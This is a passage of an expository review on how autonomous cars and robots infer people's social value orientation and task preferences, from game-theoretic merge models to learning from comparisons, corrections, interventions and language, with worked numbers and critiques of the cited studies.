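The car starts with the reward function that Schwarting's team learned from recorded traffic. It describes what drivers want for themselves, using factors such as delay, comfort and distance to other cars. The main unknown is the driver's angle φ.

For each candidate angle, the car predicts what the driver would do. The best move for the driver and the best move for the merging car depend on each other, so Schwarting's team treats the encounter as a game and looks for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of plans, one per driver, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan.

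Suppose a gap is 6 metres too short to merge into. The merging car can make up a metres by adjusting its speed, and the driver behind the gap can add b metres by dropping back. Each dislikes effort in proportion to its square, and the merging car also dislikes any shortfall that remains:

r_car = −a² − (6 − a − b)²

r_driver = −b²

If the merging car maximises only its own reward, its best reply to b is a = (6 − b)/2. A self-interested driver gains nothing by dropping back, so b is 0 and the car makes up 3 metres. A prosocial driver maximises the sum of the two rewards, which gives b = (6 − a)/2. If the car starts by making up 3 metres, this driver's best reply is 1.5, the car's next reply is 2.25 and the driver's is 1.875. The replies converge to the equilibrium of 2 metres each. An altruistic driver, who gives their own effort no weight, ends up dropping back the full 6 metres.

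In real traffic, this back-and-forth may take too many rounds. Schwarting's team instead states the mathematical conditions that every driver's best plan must meet and solves them together. No driver has to commit to a plan first, unlike in the leader–follower planner that Sadigh's team built.

The car then compares each prediction with what the driver did. The likelihood of an angle falls along a bell curve as the gap between predicted and observed movement grows. Suppose the driver drops back 1.5 metres, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the car initially gave three candidate angles equal probability.

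| Candidate | Predicted | Miss | Relative likelihood | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (0°) | 0 m | 1.5 m | 0.32 | 27% |
| Prosocial (45°) | 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.88 | 73% |
| Altruistic (90°) | 6 m | 4.5 m | 0.00004 | under 0.1% |

The real system compares whole trajectories rather than single distances. Schwarting's team also derived a second way to score an angle, by how far the observed trajectory falls short of the best one for that angle.

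Finally, the car solves the game again using the most likely angle, predicts what the driver will do next, and carries out its own part of the solution. Then it observes the traffic again and repeats the process. The car also needs its own SVO, which the designer chooses. Schwarting and colleagues suggest a prosocial angle for a cooperative car, or a more competitive one during merges. In their simulation of a left turn across oncoming traffic, the car let two egoistic drivers pass and turned in front of a third, altruistic driver who had slowed down.

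### How well the angle predicts real drivers

Schwarting's team tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table gives the squared error in predicted position, relative to the simplest model.

| Human model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Other cars keep to their lanes and don't react | 1.000 |
| Drivers react to each other, all egoistic | 0.947 |
| Drivers react, best constant SVO for each merge | 0.821 |
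| Drivers react, SVO estimated online | 0.753 |

Most of the improvement comes from the angle. A model in which drivers react to each other but are all selfish achieves only about a fifth of the total reduction in error. The 25% figure refers to squared error, and the typical error in distance falls by about 13%.

The researchers obtained the 0.821 by choosing the best constant angle separately for each merge, so it already allows for differences between drivers. They didn't report the result of assuming a single angle, such as 30°, for all 92 merges. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from recognising individuals and how much from dropping the assumption that everyone is selfish. The recordings also show people reacting to other human drivers, and people may treat an automated car differently.

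### An orientation that changes within seconds

In one of the recorded merges, both drivers looked egoistic after 2 seconds, and the second one left too little room. By 5 seconds the second driver had dropped back, and the estimate for that driver had moved towards prosocial. Once the first car was in, the second driver closed the gap and the estimate returned to egoistic.

Most people stay in the same category when they retake the slider test a week later, so a driver's orientation is unlikely to change during a single merge. Instead, it may have become easier or harder for the driver to make room. Someone might refuse to open a gap when that means braking hard, then offer one three seconds later when easing off the accelerator is enough. If the learned reward function gets that change slightly wrong, the error will distort the estimate of φ, because φ is the number the car adjusts to fit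 each driver.

Merging drivers also scored as more competitive than drivers already in the lane (p < 0.002). But the same person merges at one junction and makes room at the next, so φ probably partly reflects the driver's role here. The estimate is still useful, since the online version predicted best, but a car shouldn't store it as a fact about the person.

The estimate is also unreliable unless the two cars affect each other. Schwarting's team simulated a merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°. While the cars were still far from interacting, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It quickly converged on the true value as the merging car approached the end of its lane, then drifted away again after the merge. In the example of the 6-metre gap, if the gap is already long enough, self-interested, prosocial and altruistic drivers all stay where they are, so their behaviour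 doesn't reveal φ. A car could follow someone along an empty road for ten minutes without learning how they treat people who want to merge, and then get the useful evidence at about the time it has to decide what to do.

### Updating a belief during the merge

In the original merge, waiting had a penalty of 3, and going had an average penalty of 1 with a prosocial driver and 16 with a self-interested one. Suppose the car signals and then watches the driver for a second. A prosocial driver slows down with probability 0.7 and a self-interested one with probability 0.2. If the car began with even odds and the driver slows, Bayes' rule gives

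P(prosocial | slows) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.78

Going would now have an average penalty of 4.3, so the car should keep waiting. If the driver slows further in the next second, the belief rises to 0.92 and the penalty for going falls to 2.1. The car should then go, because going is the better choice once the belief passes 0.87. But if the driver then stops slowing, which a self-interested driver is more likely to do, the belief drops to 0.82 and the car should wait.

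Watching the driver helps only a little. A car that goes only after seeing the driver slow down twice has an average penalty of 2.77, compared with 3 if it always waits and 2 if it knows the driver's type. About half of prosocial drivers (51%) slow down only once or not at all, so the car waits for them needlessly.

The calculation also treats the two observations as independent evidence. A driver who has begun to brake will usually still be braking a tenth of a second later, whatever their character. If the car applied the same update ten times a second, half a second of braking would make it 99.8% sure that the driver was prosocial, which is far more confidence than the evidence justifies.

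Another simplification is that the car uses the driver's braking only to judge what kind of person the driver is, and then relies on how often that kind of person yields. But a driver who is already slowing down is more likely to yield this time, whatever their type.

### Predicting the yield directly

In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the driver behind a gap intends to yield rather than pass. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, with probabilities attached. It combines the driver's SVO with the two cars' relative speed, acceleration and distance. They trained it on 36 lane-change conflicts recorded on US Highway 101, in which the driver yielded 16 times and passed 20 times. Each conflict supplies 61 video frames, so the 2,196 training samples represent only 36 encounters.

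Drivers in the yielding cases had higher SVO angles, which looks like evidence that prosocial people yield. But the way Wang and colleagues calculate the angle makes this result almost automatic:

φ = arctan(distance the other car covers / distance the driver covers)

Both distances are measured over the same short time step, so the formula compares speeds. Two cars travelling at the same speed give 45°, the textbook prosocial value, even if neither driver has noticed the other. The angle is 56° if the driver is doing 20 metres per second and the other car 30, and 34° if the speeds are reversed. A driver who brakes therefore scores as more prosocial, whatever the reason for braking. The researchers also used the SVO scores, along with who got through first, to label the cases as yielding or passing. Since the network treats its cues as independent once the intention is known, it counts much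 of the information about speed twice.

The network may still predict yielding well, because relative speed is a sensible cue. Wang and colleagues report that adding its estimates to a lane-changing policy made the simulated car safer and more efficient than the alternatives they tried. The surrounding cars followed standard traffic formulas, so the test can't show whether the angle reflects anything about people's concern for others.

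### Generous, or not in a hurry

Even with a better formula for SVO, it may be hard to tell whether a driver yields because they care about the other person or because they have time to spare. Suppose yielding lowers a driver's own reward by c and raises the merging driver's reward by g, and the driver gives the other's reward a weight w relative to their own. The value of yielding is −c + w × g. Dana is in a bit of a hurry but cares about others as much as about herself (c = 1, w = 1). Eli is in no hurry and cares about others half as much as Dana does (c = 0, w = 0.5). The table gives the value of yielding for each driver and the chance that they yield under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1.

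| Merging driver's gain | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| g = 2 | +1 (73%) | +1 (73%) |
| g = 0 | −1 (27%) | 0 (50%) |
| g = 6 | +5 (99.3%) | +3 (95%) |

When the merging driver gains 2, Dana and Eli behave identically, so a car can't tell them apart by observing more merges of this kind. If it assumes that yielding costs everyone 1, as a reward function learned from typical drivers might, it will infer that Eli is fully prosocial. This mistake doesn't affect its predictions for merges with the same stakes, but it can when the stakes change. If the merging driver gains nothing, the car predicts that Eli will yield 27% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

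In *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) have the car jointly estimate a driver's SVO, which is one of four types, and the weights the driver places on keeping a safe distance, saving time and avoiding effort, such as braking or changing lanes. The car starts by treating every combination of type and weights as equally likely, then updates these probabilities as it observes the driver. It can therefore consider both that a driver is hurried but generous and that the driver is relaxed but less generous, until the driver's behaviour favours one explanation.

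The model still relies on a fixed assumption about what drivers think other people want. Li and colleagues assume that a driver who takes someone else's interests into account gives that person's safety, time and effort equal weight, because the driver can't know their actual priorities. They report that their system merged into recorded highway traffic faster than the human drivers had. This is good evidence for the planner, but it can't confirm that the system correctly inferred why anyone behaved as they did, because the recorded drivers' motives are unknown.

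### Watching the same person with different partners

Observing Dana and Eli each with two kinds of partner is enough to estimate w, because a driver's value of yielding is a straight line in g, the partner's gain, with slope w. One kind of partner gives only one point on the line, and finding the slope takes two. Dana's yielding rates of 73% and 27% in the table correspond to values of +1 and −1. Her value changes by 2 when the partner's gain changes by 2, so her w is 1. Eli's value changes by 1 for the same difference in gain, so his w is 0.5.

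This only works if the robot knows what each partner stands to gain, and partners' wants are usually hidden too. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that a robot can recover everyone's wants and everyone's altruism together if it sees people in different groups. They write the reward that person i acts on as

R_i = r_i + λ_i × (average of the other people's r)

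Here r_i is the intrinsic reward, meaning what the person wants for themselves, and λ_i is their altruism level. With two people, λ is the tangent of the SVO angle, so it is 0 for a self-interested person, 1 for a prosocial one and −1 for a competitive one.

A robot can't determine people's intrinsic rewards by watching a single group, because many different rewards would produce the same behaviour, even if the robot already knows how altruistic everyone is. Suppose instead that Dana, Eli and a third driver, Femi, meet in all three pairs, so that each appears with two partners. If behaviour differs enough between the pairs, the robot can identify each altruism level exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant added to every outcome, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. The same approach works for a game with n players, where one extra person is enough to give everyone two different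 groups.

To see why the proof works, suppose the robot overestimates Dana's altruism. It could compensate by adjusting its estimate of her intrinsic reward, or her partner's, so that its predictions still match her behaviour with Eli. But the same overestimate has a different effect with Femi, who wants different things, so no single adjustment fixes the predictions for both pairs.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. People must know what the others in their group want. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with one another, but it fails for drivers on a motorway, who don't know how late the stranger in the next lane is. Each person must also be equally altruistic towards everyone, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who is kind to people but indifferent to robots. Finally, everyone must play a quantal response equilibrium, the counterpart of a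 Nash equilibrium for Boltzmann-rational players, and the robot must know the β they play with.

Whether groups differ enough is hard to check in practice, so Villin and Dimitrakakis also developed two Bayesian methods that require neither this check nor a known β. One assumes the equilibrium and looks for rewards and altruism levels that make the observed actions likely. The other doesn't assume the equilibrium, but first estimates how each person tends to act in each situation, then favours rewards and altruism levels under which those tendencies are close to a sensible response to how the others act.

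The comparison used randomly generated three-player games with four simulated players, and every method received the same amount of data. Errors in estimated altruism are scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Assumes an equilibrium | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | – | 0.855 |
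| MAAIRL, an earlier method | – | 3.313 |

The equilibrium method did surprisingly well with one group, probably because the simulated players played the kind of equilibrium it assumes. Real people won't do so as neatly. The method was much less reliable in four-player games. The behaviour-first method had the lowest error here but depended heavily on seeing several groups.

A second experiment shows how a robot can go wrong if it confuses a person's altruism with their wants. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen, each with their own reward for cooking, delivering food or both. All were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, and could block each other from the cooking pot. A robot that ignored the antisocial motive might conclude that a chef enjoys standing in front of the pot. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner and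 chose how much weight it gave to the remaining chef's inferred wants.

With the behaviour-first method and data from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the chefs' true wants. With MAMQL, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse. A partner that is wrong about what someone wants pursues the wrong thing harder as it becomes more "altruistic". The robot is supposed to help the chef, so separating wants from altruism matters for users as well as bystanders.

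No humans took part in either experiment. The approach seems better suited to a robot in a kitchen or warehouse, where the same people work together in changing combinations, than to a car that encounters most drivers only once.

### How people read each other's motives

People face the same problem with each other. In one of two experiments in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), 83 students watched four computer-controlled characters divide points and predicted their next choices. A single choice was rarely enough to identify a character. The utilitarian, selfish and competitive characters would all take 4 extra points for themselves even if the other player lost 2. A character that gave up 2 points so that the other player gained 4 could not be selfish or competitive, but it could be either the utilitarian or the fourth character, a masochist that preferred to lose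 points.

The students' predictions fitted a model in which people gradually update a belief over a continuous range of preferences. The model's total prediction error was 5,811, compared with 13,272 for random guessing and 16,905 for a model that sorts people into the standard SVO types. This is weaker evidence against types than it appears, because Stanley and colleagues fitted the continuous model to each student but gave the type-based model fixed starting beliefs. The result is still a reason to be wary of examples like the merge, where every driver is one of two types.

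In the other experiment, 73 students played against each other. On average they valued their own points about three times as much as the other player's, which corresponds to an SVO of about 18°. About 27% put a negative weight on the other player's points. Wanting to come out ahead was largely unrelated to wanting others to do badly, and a robot that estimates only an angle cannot represent the difference.

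People also infer SVO from facial expressions, evidence that most automated cars don't have. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, by Terada, de Melo and colleagues, models how people combine this evidence with a person's choices. In the model, someone who has just exploited a partner looks more prosocial if they show regret and more self-interested if they show joy. The paper applies the model to data from 711 people who each played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a counterpart with programmed expressions. The model's SVO estimates correlated at 0.36 with people's ratings of the counterpart's reputation, and its predictions of cooperation correlated at 0.42 with what people expected. It therefore explains less than a fifth of the variation in either judgement.

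Facial expressions can reveal a motive that a person's choice leaves unclear, but they can also mislead. When the counterpart played an exploitative strategy with cooperative expressions, the model of Terada and colleagues shifted towards a prosocial estimate. A robot that works beside people could use the same cues, but it could also be misled by them. At motorway speed, a self-driving car can observe little beyond how the other car moves.

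## Inferring one person's task preferences from choices, corrections and words

A robot's user, unlike a driver in the next lane, can answer its questions, show it what to do, push its arm, stop it or tell it what is wrong.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats these kinds of feedback as choices. The person picks one option from a set, and each option stands for one or more motions. The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann-rational model:

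P(option | θ) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the motions it stands for)

| Feedback | The person chooses from | Each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the motions the robot shows | that motion |
| Demonstration | every motion the robot could make | that motion |
| Physical correction | every push they could give | the robot's planned motion, bent by the push |
| Instruction | everything they could say | all motions that fit the words, weighted equally |

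### Comparing two motions

Suppose, as before, that a new user is equally likely to have Ann's weights or Ben's. The robot shows the user the short route (4 seconds, 20 centimetres from the user) and the long one (6 seconds, 60 centimetres) and asks which is better. Ann prefers the short route and Ben the long one, each by one unit of reward. At β = 1, one answer in favour of the long route raises the robot's probability that the user has Ben's weights from 0.50 to 0.73, and three such answers raise it to 0.95.

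Each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7, so the belief depends only on the lead, meaning how many more times the user has picked one route than the other. A user who picks the long route twice and the short route once leaves the belief at 0.73, the same as after a single answer. To be 99% sure, the robot needs a lead of five answers. A user who has Ben's weights will still pick the short route 27% of the time, so building that lead takes about 11 questions on average, more than most people would put up with for one weight.

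Real motions also tend to differ in several ways at once. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shows a user two ways to set a table. In one, it closes the cupboards and serves snacks before laying out the dishes. In the other, it leaves the cupboards open and lays out the dishes first. A user who picks the first way may care about the cupboards, the order or both.

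Narcomey and colleagues simulated users with three such preferences and tried to identify all three from ten answers. When the answers contained no mistakes, a simple rule that picked any set of preferences consistent with all ten was right 90% of the time. At β = 1 it was right only 7% of the time, because one mistaken answer is enough to rule out the true set. The best neural network they trained was right 22% of the time at β = 1. The questions were fixed in advance, so the robot could not ask easier ones.

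### Choosing the next question

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast a user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. If it tries to halve the range with each question, it first asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

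They choose questions by information gain instead, which is the difference between two uncertainties:

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty when answering

The table applies this to Ann and Ben. Each question compares the short route with a different alternative, and the robot starts at 50–50. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Alternative route | Who prefers it | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information |
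|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 s, 24 cm | Ben, by 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 6 s, 60 cm | Ben, by 1 | 1 bit | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 8 s, 100 cm | Ben, by 2 | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 8 s, 20 cm | neither | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

In the first three rows, Ann prefers the short route by as much as Ben prefers the alternative. The third question is the best because Ann and Ben disagree on it and each would find it fairly easy. One answer to it moves the belief to 0.88, while the original question takes two answers to do the same. The last question is even easier but useless, because both would reject a route that is slower and no further away.

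An older method, volume removal, chooses questions to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. It considers only the robot's uncertainty, so it rates the first three questions as equally good. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it would rate showing the user the same motion twice just as highly. They argue that it works in practice only because the search for the highest-rated question usually gets stuck on a more useful one.

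The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question places a burden on the user, such as taking up their time, the robot should stop once no question would yield enough information to justify that burden. After three consistent answers, repeating the original question would yield only 0.03 bits, down from 0.16. In simulations and in a user study with a Fetch robot, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier. The robot also learned faster in the simulations.

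Bıyık gets more information from each question by asking people to rank several motions or to answer on a scale. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) starts with demonstrations, which are richer evidence than answers to questions, and then uses questions to fine-tune the estimate of the person's preferences.

### Showing the robot what to do

A demonstration shows the robot a whole motion, but what the robot can infer from it depends on which other motions the person could have chosen. Suppose the user moves the arm by hand and can choose the short route, the long one or the wide one (8 seconds, 100 centimetres). Ben likes the wide route best and Ann likes it least. If the user demonstrates the wide route, the probability the robot assigns to Ben's weights rises from 50% to 88%.

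Suppose the user demonstrates the long route. Choosing it in the two-way comparison raised the belief to 73%, but here it is the second choice for both Ann and Ben. Each would demonstrate it 24% of the time, so the belief stays at 50%. A robot that wrongly thought the wide route was impossible would treat the same demonstration as evidence for Ben.

The robot also has to work out why the person chose the path. A user who moves a cup in a wide arc may be avoiding the laptop, the edge of the table or their own lap, and one demonstration can fit all three explanations. More demonstrations help if the objects are in different places each time, but giving them takes effort.

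### Pushing the robot's arm

In a physical correction, the robot starts the task and the person pushes it to change only the part they dislike. The formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* spreads that push smoothly along the planned path, then scores the resulting path against the paths other pushes would have produced.

Suppose the robot is taking the short route and the user pushes its arm onto the long one. If the robot assumes this was the best possible push, it treats the push like a demonstration. Its belief then stays at 50%, because the user could have pushed harder and reached the wide route. If the robot assumes only that the new path is better than the planned one, it treats the push as a pairwise choice, and its belief rises to 73%. The second assumption seems safer, because people often push only until the motion is acceptable.

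In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) create small variations of the path the person produced and train a neural network to score the person's version higher. The network needs no list of features, which helps with tasks the designer didn't foresee. In their experiments with robot arms, the method learned more accurately than earlier ones, especially when the task was new or unexpected.

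If the features are known, a robot can combine all its evidence by multiplication:

P(θ | all feedback) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ) × P(corrections | θ) × P(comparisons | θ) × P(θ)

One comparison in favour of the long route multiplies the odds of Ben's weights over Ann's by 2.7, and a demonstration of the wide route multiplies them by 7.4. Together they give odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. Multiplying them assumes that each piece of feedback is independent once θ is known. But if someone demonstrates a path because the robot has just ignored their push, the demonstration largely repeats the push, and the robot becomes too confident.

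All these likelihoods also assume that the feedback concerns something the robot is able to represent.

### Stepping in

The timing of a person's takeover is also evidence of their preferences. Existing methods often learn only from what the person does next, and only for that situation, so the robot may repeat the same mistake a moment later.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a simulated car forecasts its own path for the next second and shows it to a supervisor, who takes over if it leads to trouble. The software then records that the supervisor prefers their own action to the car's, both in the current state and in each of the next four forecast states, which cover 0.4 seconds. The likelihood is the two-option Boltzmann formula, but it uses the log-probability of each action under the car's policy in place of the reward, so the car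 learns how to act without learning a reward function.

After 10,000 training steps with a real human supervisor, the car completed 76% of its test drives, while the best earlier method completed 46%. The supervisor was in control for 29% of the steps, compared with 49% under the earlier method. Using more than about four forecast states made the results worse, because a steering correction that suits the present stops being right further into the forecast.

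Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, and they tested their method only in simulation. The result is good evidence that a robot can learn more from each intervention. But avoiding a crash isn't much of a personal preference, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish a passenger who likes a brisk ride from one who gets carsick.

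*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) infers preferences from the robot's motion both before and after a person intervenes. It uses 876 corrections by 120 real people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. One hypothesis is that the person finds the robot's behaviour steadily worse until they step in, so the earlier of any two neighbouring moments before the intervention is treated as preferred. Another is that the behaviour first improves and then deteriorates. After the intervention, the method treats the corrected motion as better than the planned one, either as a whole or at each matching point.

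Wang trained a separate neural network on each kind of comparison, then tested each network on inferring where the person wanted the arm to go and predicting how soon the person would step in. On the first task, an error of 0 meant a perfect match to the target distribution.

| Comparisons used | Error in inferred goal | Error in predicted timing |
|---|---|---|
| Before: steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
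| Before: better, then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |
| After: corrected against planned, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| After: corrected against planned, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |

The way people correct therefore predicted their goal better than the timing of their corrections did, but the timing better predicted their next intervention. A model that combined the first and third rows did about as well as the better of the two on each task. It also beat an adapted version of MILE, an earlier method that learns from both timing and corrections (p < 0.001 on both tasks).

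The combined model worked about as well on people who weren't in the training data. This is useful for a robot that meets a new user, but it also suggests that the model learned how people in general correct a robot rather than what sets one user apart. All the tests used recorded data, and no robot has yet acted on the learned values, so we don't know whether people would need to correct such a robot less.

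### Telling the robot

Under the formula for instructions, a person chooses words according to the average reward of the motions that fit them. Suppose the user can say "be quick", which fits only the short route, or "keep away from me", which fits the long and wide ones. On average, the motions that fit "keep away from me" are worth 1.5 more than the short route for Ben and 1.5 less for Ann. If the user says "keep away from me", the robot's belief that the user has Ben's weights rises from 50% to 82%.

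For a robot to learn from a person's words, its designer has to decide which other instructions the person might have given, and there is no natural list of these. An instruction to keep away from something also leaves the required distance unspecified. But language can reveal the reason for a preference. Someone who says "don't spill coffee on my laptop" has named the object that matters, which the robot would have to guess from a demonstration.

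*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to determine which features matter and demonstrations to determine how much each one matters. In its system, FLEX, a language model edits the feature list after each spoken or typed correction. The model can add a feature, broaden one (from laptops to all electronics, for example) or remove one that no longer matters. It proposes the new list directly, without calculating probabilities for the alternatives. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.

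The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods in a simulated navigation task, scoring each from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. When a correction called for all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that could only remove features scored 0.83, a language model that rewrote the list in one go scored 0.78, and a method that could only add features scored 0.69.

Twelve people then corrected a simulated robot arm in their own words. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance and for understanding what they meant. However, the researchers had told them which behaviour to aim for, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study did not test FLEX on people's own preferences.

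FLEX also ignores information about the strength of a preference, so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't directly change the laptop's weight. It also relies on a language model's common sense, which fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Learning matters most for users with such preferences, since a good default would already suit everyone else.

### Does adapting to the user help?

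Most of these studies measure how accurately a robot learns. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their preferences.

Participants played a soldier searching a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a software adviser (the "robot" in this study) recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took extra time, but meeting a gunman without it reduced the soldier's health. The reward function gave time and health weights that summed to 1, so the adviser had only one number to learn.

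It learned this number by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, from whether the person took its advice. The human model says that people follow a recommendation out of trust with probability t, and otherwise choose for themselves by the Boltzmann formula:

P(follows the advice) = t + (1 − t) × q

Here q is the chance that they would have chosen the recommended action anyway. Suppose the advice is one unit better for a person who puts health first and one unit worse for a person who puts time first, with β = 1. If t is 0.8 and the person follows the advice, the adviser's belief that they put health first rises only from 50% to 53%, because both types usually comply. If the person refuses, the adviser's belief that they put time first rises from 50% to 73%, whatever the value of t. In this model, the adviser learns less from each agreement when the person trusts it more.

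Each of the 12 participants completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each kind of adviser:

- The non-learner assumed that the person's weights were the same as its own.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and choices, but based its advice on its own weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and based its advice on them.

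On a trust questionnaire after each mission, the adaptive learner scored higher than the non-learner (p = 0.001) and the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.014). People also followed its advice more often than either alternative's. On a simpler trust rating at the last site, it had a clear lead only over the non-learner, and its lead over the non-adaptive learner narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

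Bhat and colleagues also conclude that performance improved, but they report results on trust and agreement, not on time saved or injuries avoided. The participants were all engineering students, and learning a single unknown weight is close to the easiest case of preference learning. The comparison also favoured adaptation, because the two non-adaptive advisers used fixed weights taken from a uniform distribution, not from data about what people usually want.

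A follow-up, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), tested this last point in two experiments with 54 participants in total. In the first, the advisers started from the typical preferences of earlier participants, and adapting to the individual brought no apparent benefit. In the second, they started from a uniform distribution again, and adapting increased trust and made people think the team had performed better, although its objective performance stayed the same.

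If one person wants speed and another wants safety, a robot can serve each of them better without raising any score that judges both by the same standard, so the unchanged performance doesn't rule out a benefit from adapting. But without a performance gain, the case for adapting rests on what participants felt. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024) also reports simulations in which the adaptive strategy maintained trust across the full range of human values. This suggests that adaptation matters most for people whose values are far from the default, which an average over typical participants could easily hide.

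### Preferences written by language models

Bayesian methods need a list of candidate reward functions, which is hard to write for a task like tidying a house. Several recent systems instead have a language model infer the person's preference and write it down as a sentence.

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, built a tidying robot that learns from instructions and from what people rearrange afterwards. It uses in-context learning, which means that its language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model) gets the earlier feedback in its prompt and its parameters don't change. The table compares the model with and without in-context learning on tabletops with 5 to 10 objects. The first score measures how similar the inferred preference is to the true one, with 1 for identical meaning. The second rates how well the robot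 applied the preference in new scenes.

| Objects | Preference inferred: with / without | Preference applied: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and cylinders | 0.95 / 0.47 | 85.5 / 66.7 |
| Everyday items | 0.86 / 0.39 | 93.3 / 89.0 |

With everyday items, the model applied the preference almost as well without in-context learning. This may be because language models already encode many common human preferences, as the researchers noticed. The researchers chose all the preferences themselves, such as laying objects flat instead of stacking them. They also demonstrated the system on a real robot arm, but nobody taught it how they like their own table arranged.

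*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that learns a user's preferences by asking questions. It looks through a few example tasks for choices that depend on taste, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks only about those the conversation hasn't settled. It then writes a short list of rules. If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it may ask again, and it accepts a revised rule only if that rule does at least as well as the old one on earlier decisions.

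The tests used three sets of household decisions in which several actions met the request but only one matched the user's preference. The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over four language models.

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying objects away | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| TidyBot: rules from labelled examples | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
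| Labelled examples in the prompt | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| GATE: conversation in the prompt | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| CIPHER: learns from continual corrections | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| CLIPR: rules from conversation | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

CLIPR outperforms other methods most clearly at fetching objects, where the user has a strict order of favourites. In the kitchen task, it only matches a model that is given labelled examples, though CLIPR is not. It makes up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER. But more than half of its choices in the tidying task were wrong.

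In these tests, another language model with a fixed list of preferences played the user. When Hyk and Saisubramanian told this simulated user to give misleading answers, CLIPR accepted 8 of the 33 resulting rule changes. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay the same and that the user reports whether each decision was right, which a real user may soon tire of doing.

"Transferable" here means that the preferences carry over to new situations and other language models, not to other people. A model often did about as well with rules written by a different model as with its own, and sometimes better.

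Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 real people, using kitchen scenarios. On situations like those in the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 70% for GATE and 61% for CIPHER. On unfamiliar situations the figures were 87%, 85% and 81%, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not significant. All three methods did better on the unfamiliar situations, so these were probably not as hard as the researchers intended.

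Almost all participants (96.7%) agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, but the rules could still differ from what a user meant. In one published excerpt, a user who was asked about drinks with a meal wanted them cold, with no caffeine after 2 pm. CLIPR turned this into rules to serve all drinks cold and avoid caffeine after lunch. Under these rules, someone who ate lunch at noon would get no coffee at 1 pm, and any coffee served earlier would be cold. The user could read the rules and correct them, which would be much harder with a list of numerical weights.

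## Learning from many people who disagree

A robot that learns about each new user from scratch has to ask that user many questions, such as the 11 or so it took to tell Ann's weights from Ben's. A manufacturer with thousands of robots in use could use what earlier users said, but those users disagree. There are four main ways to handle that disagreement.

| Design | What the robot learns | Labels it needs | Whom it fails |
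|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | one reward function for everyone | a few per person, which can be anonymous | minorities, and people to whom one option matters a great deal |
| Individual | a separate reward function for each person | many from every person | people who give few or careless labels |
| Types | a few reward functions, and which one suits each person | some from each person, with a record of who gave them | people who fit no type |
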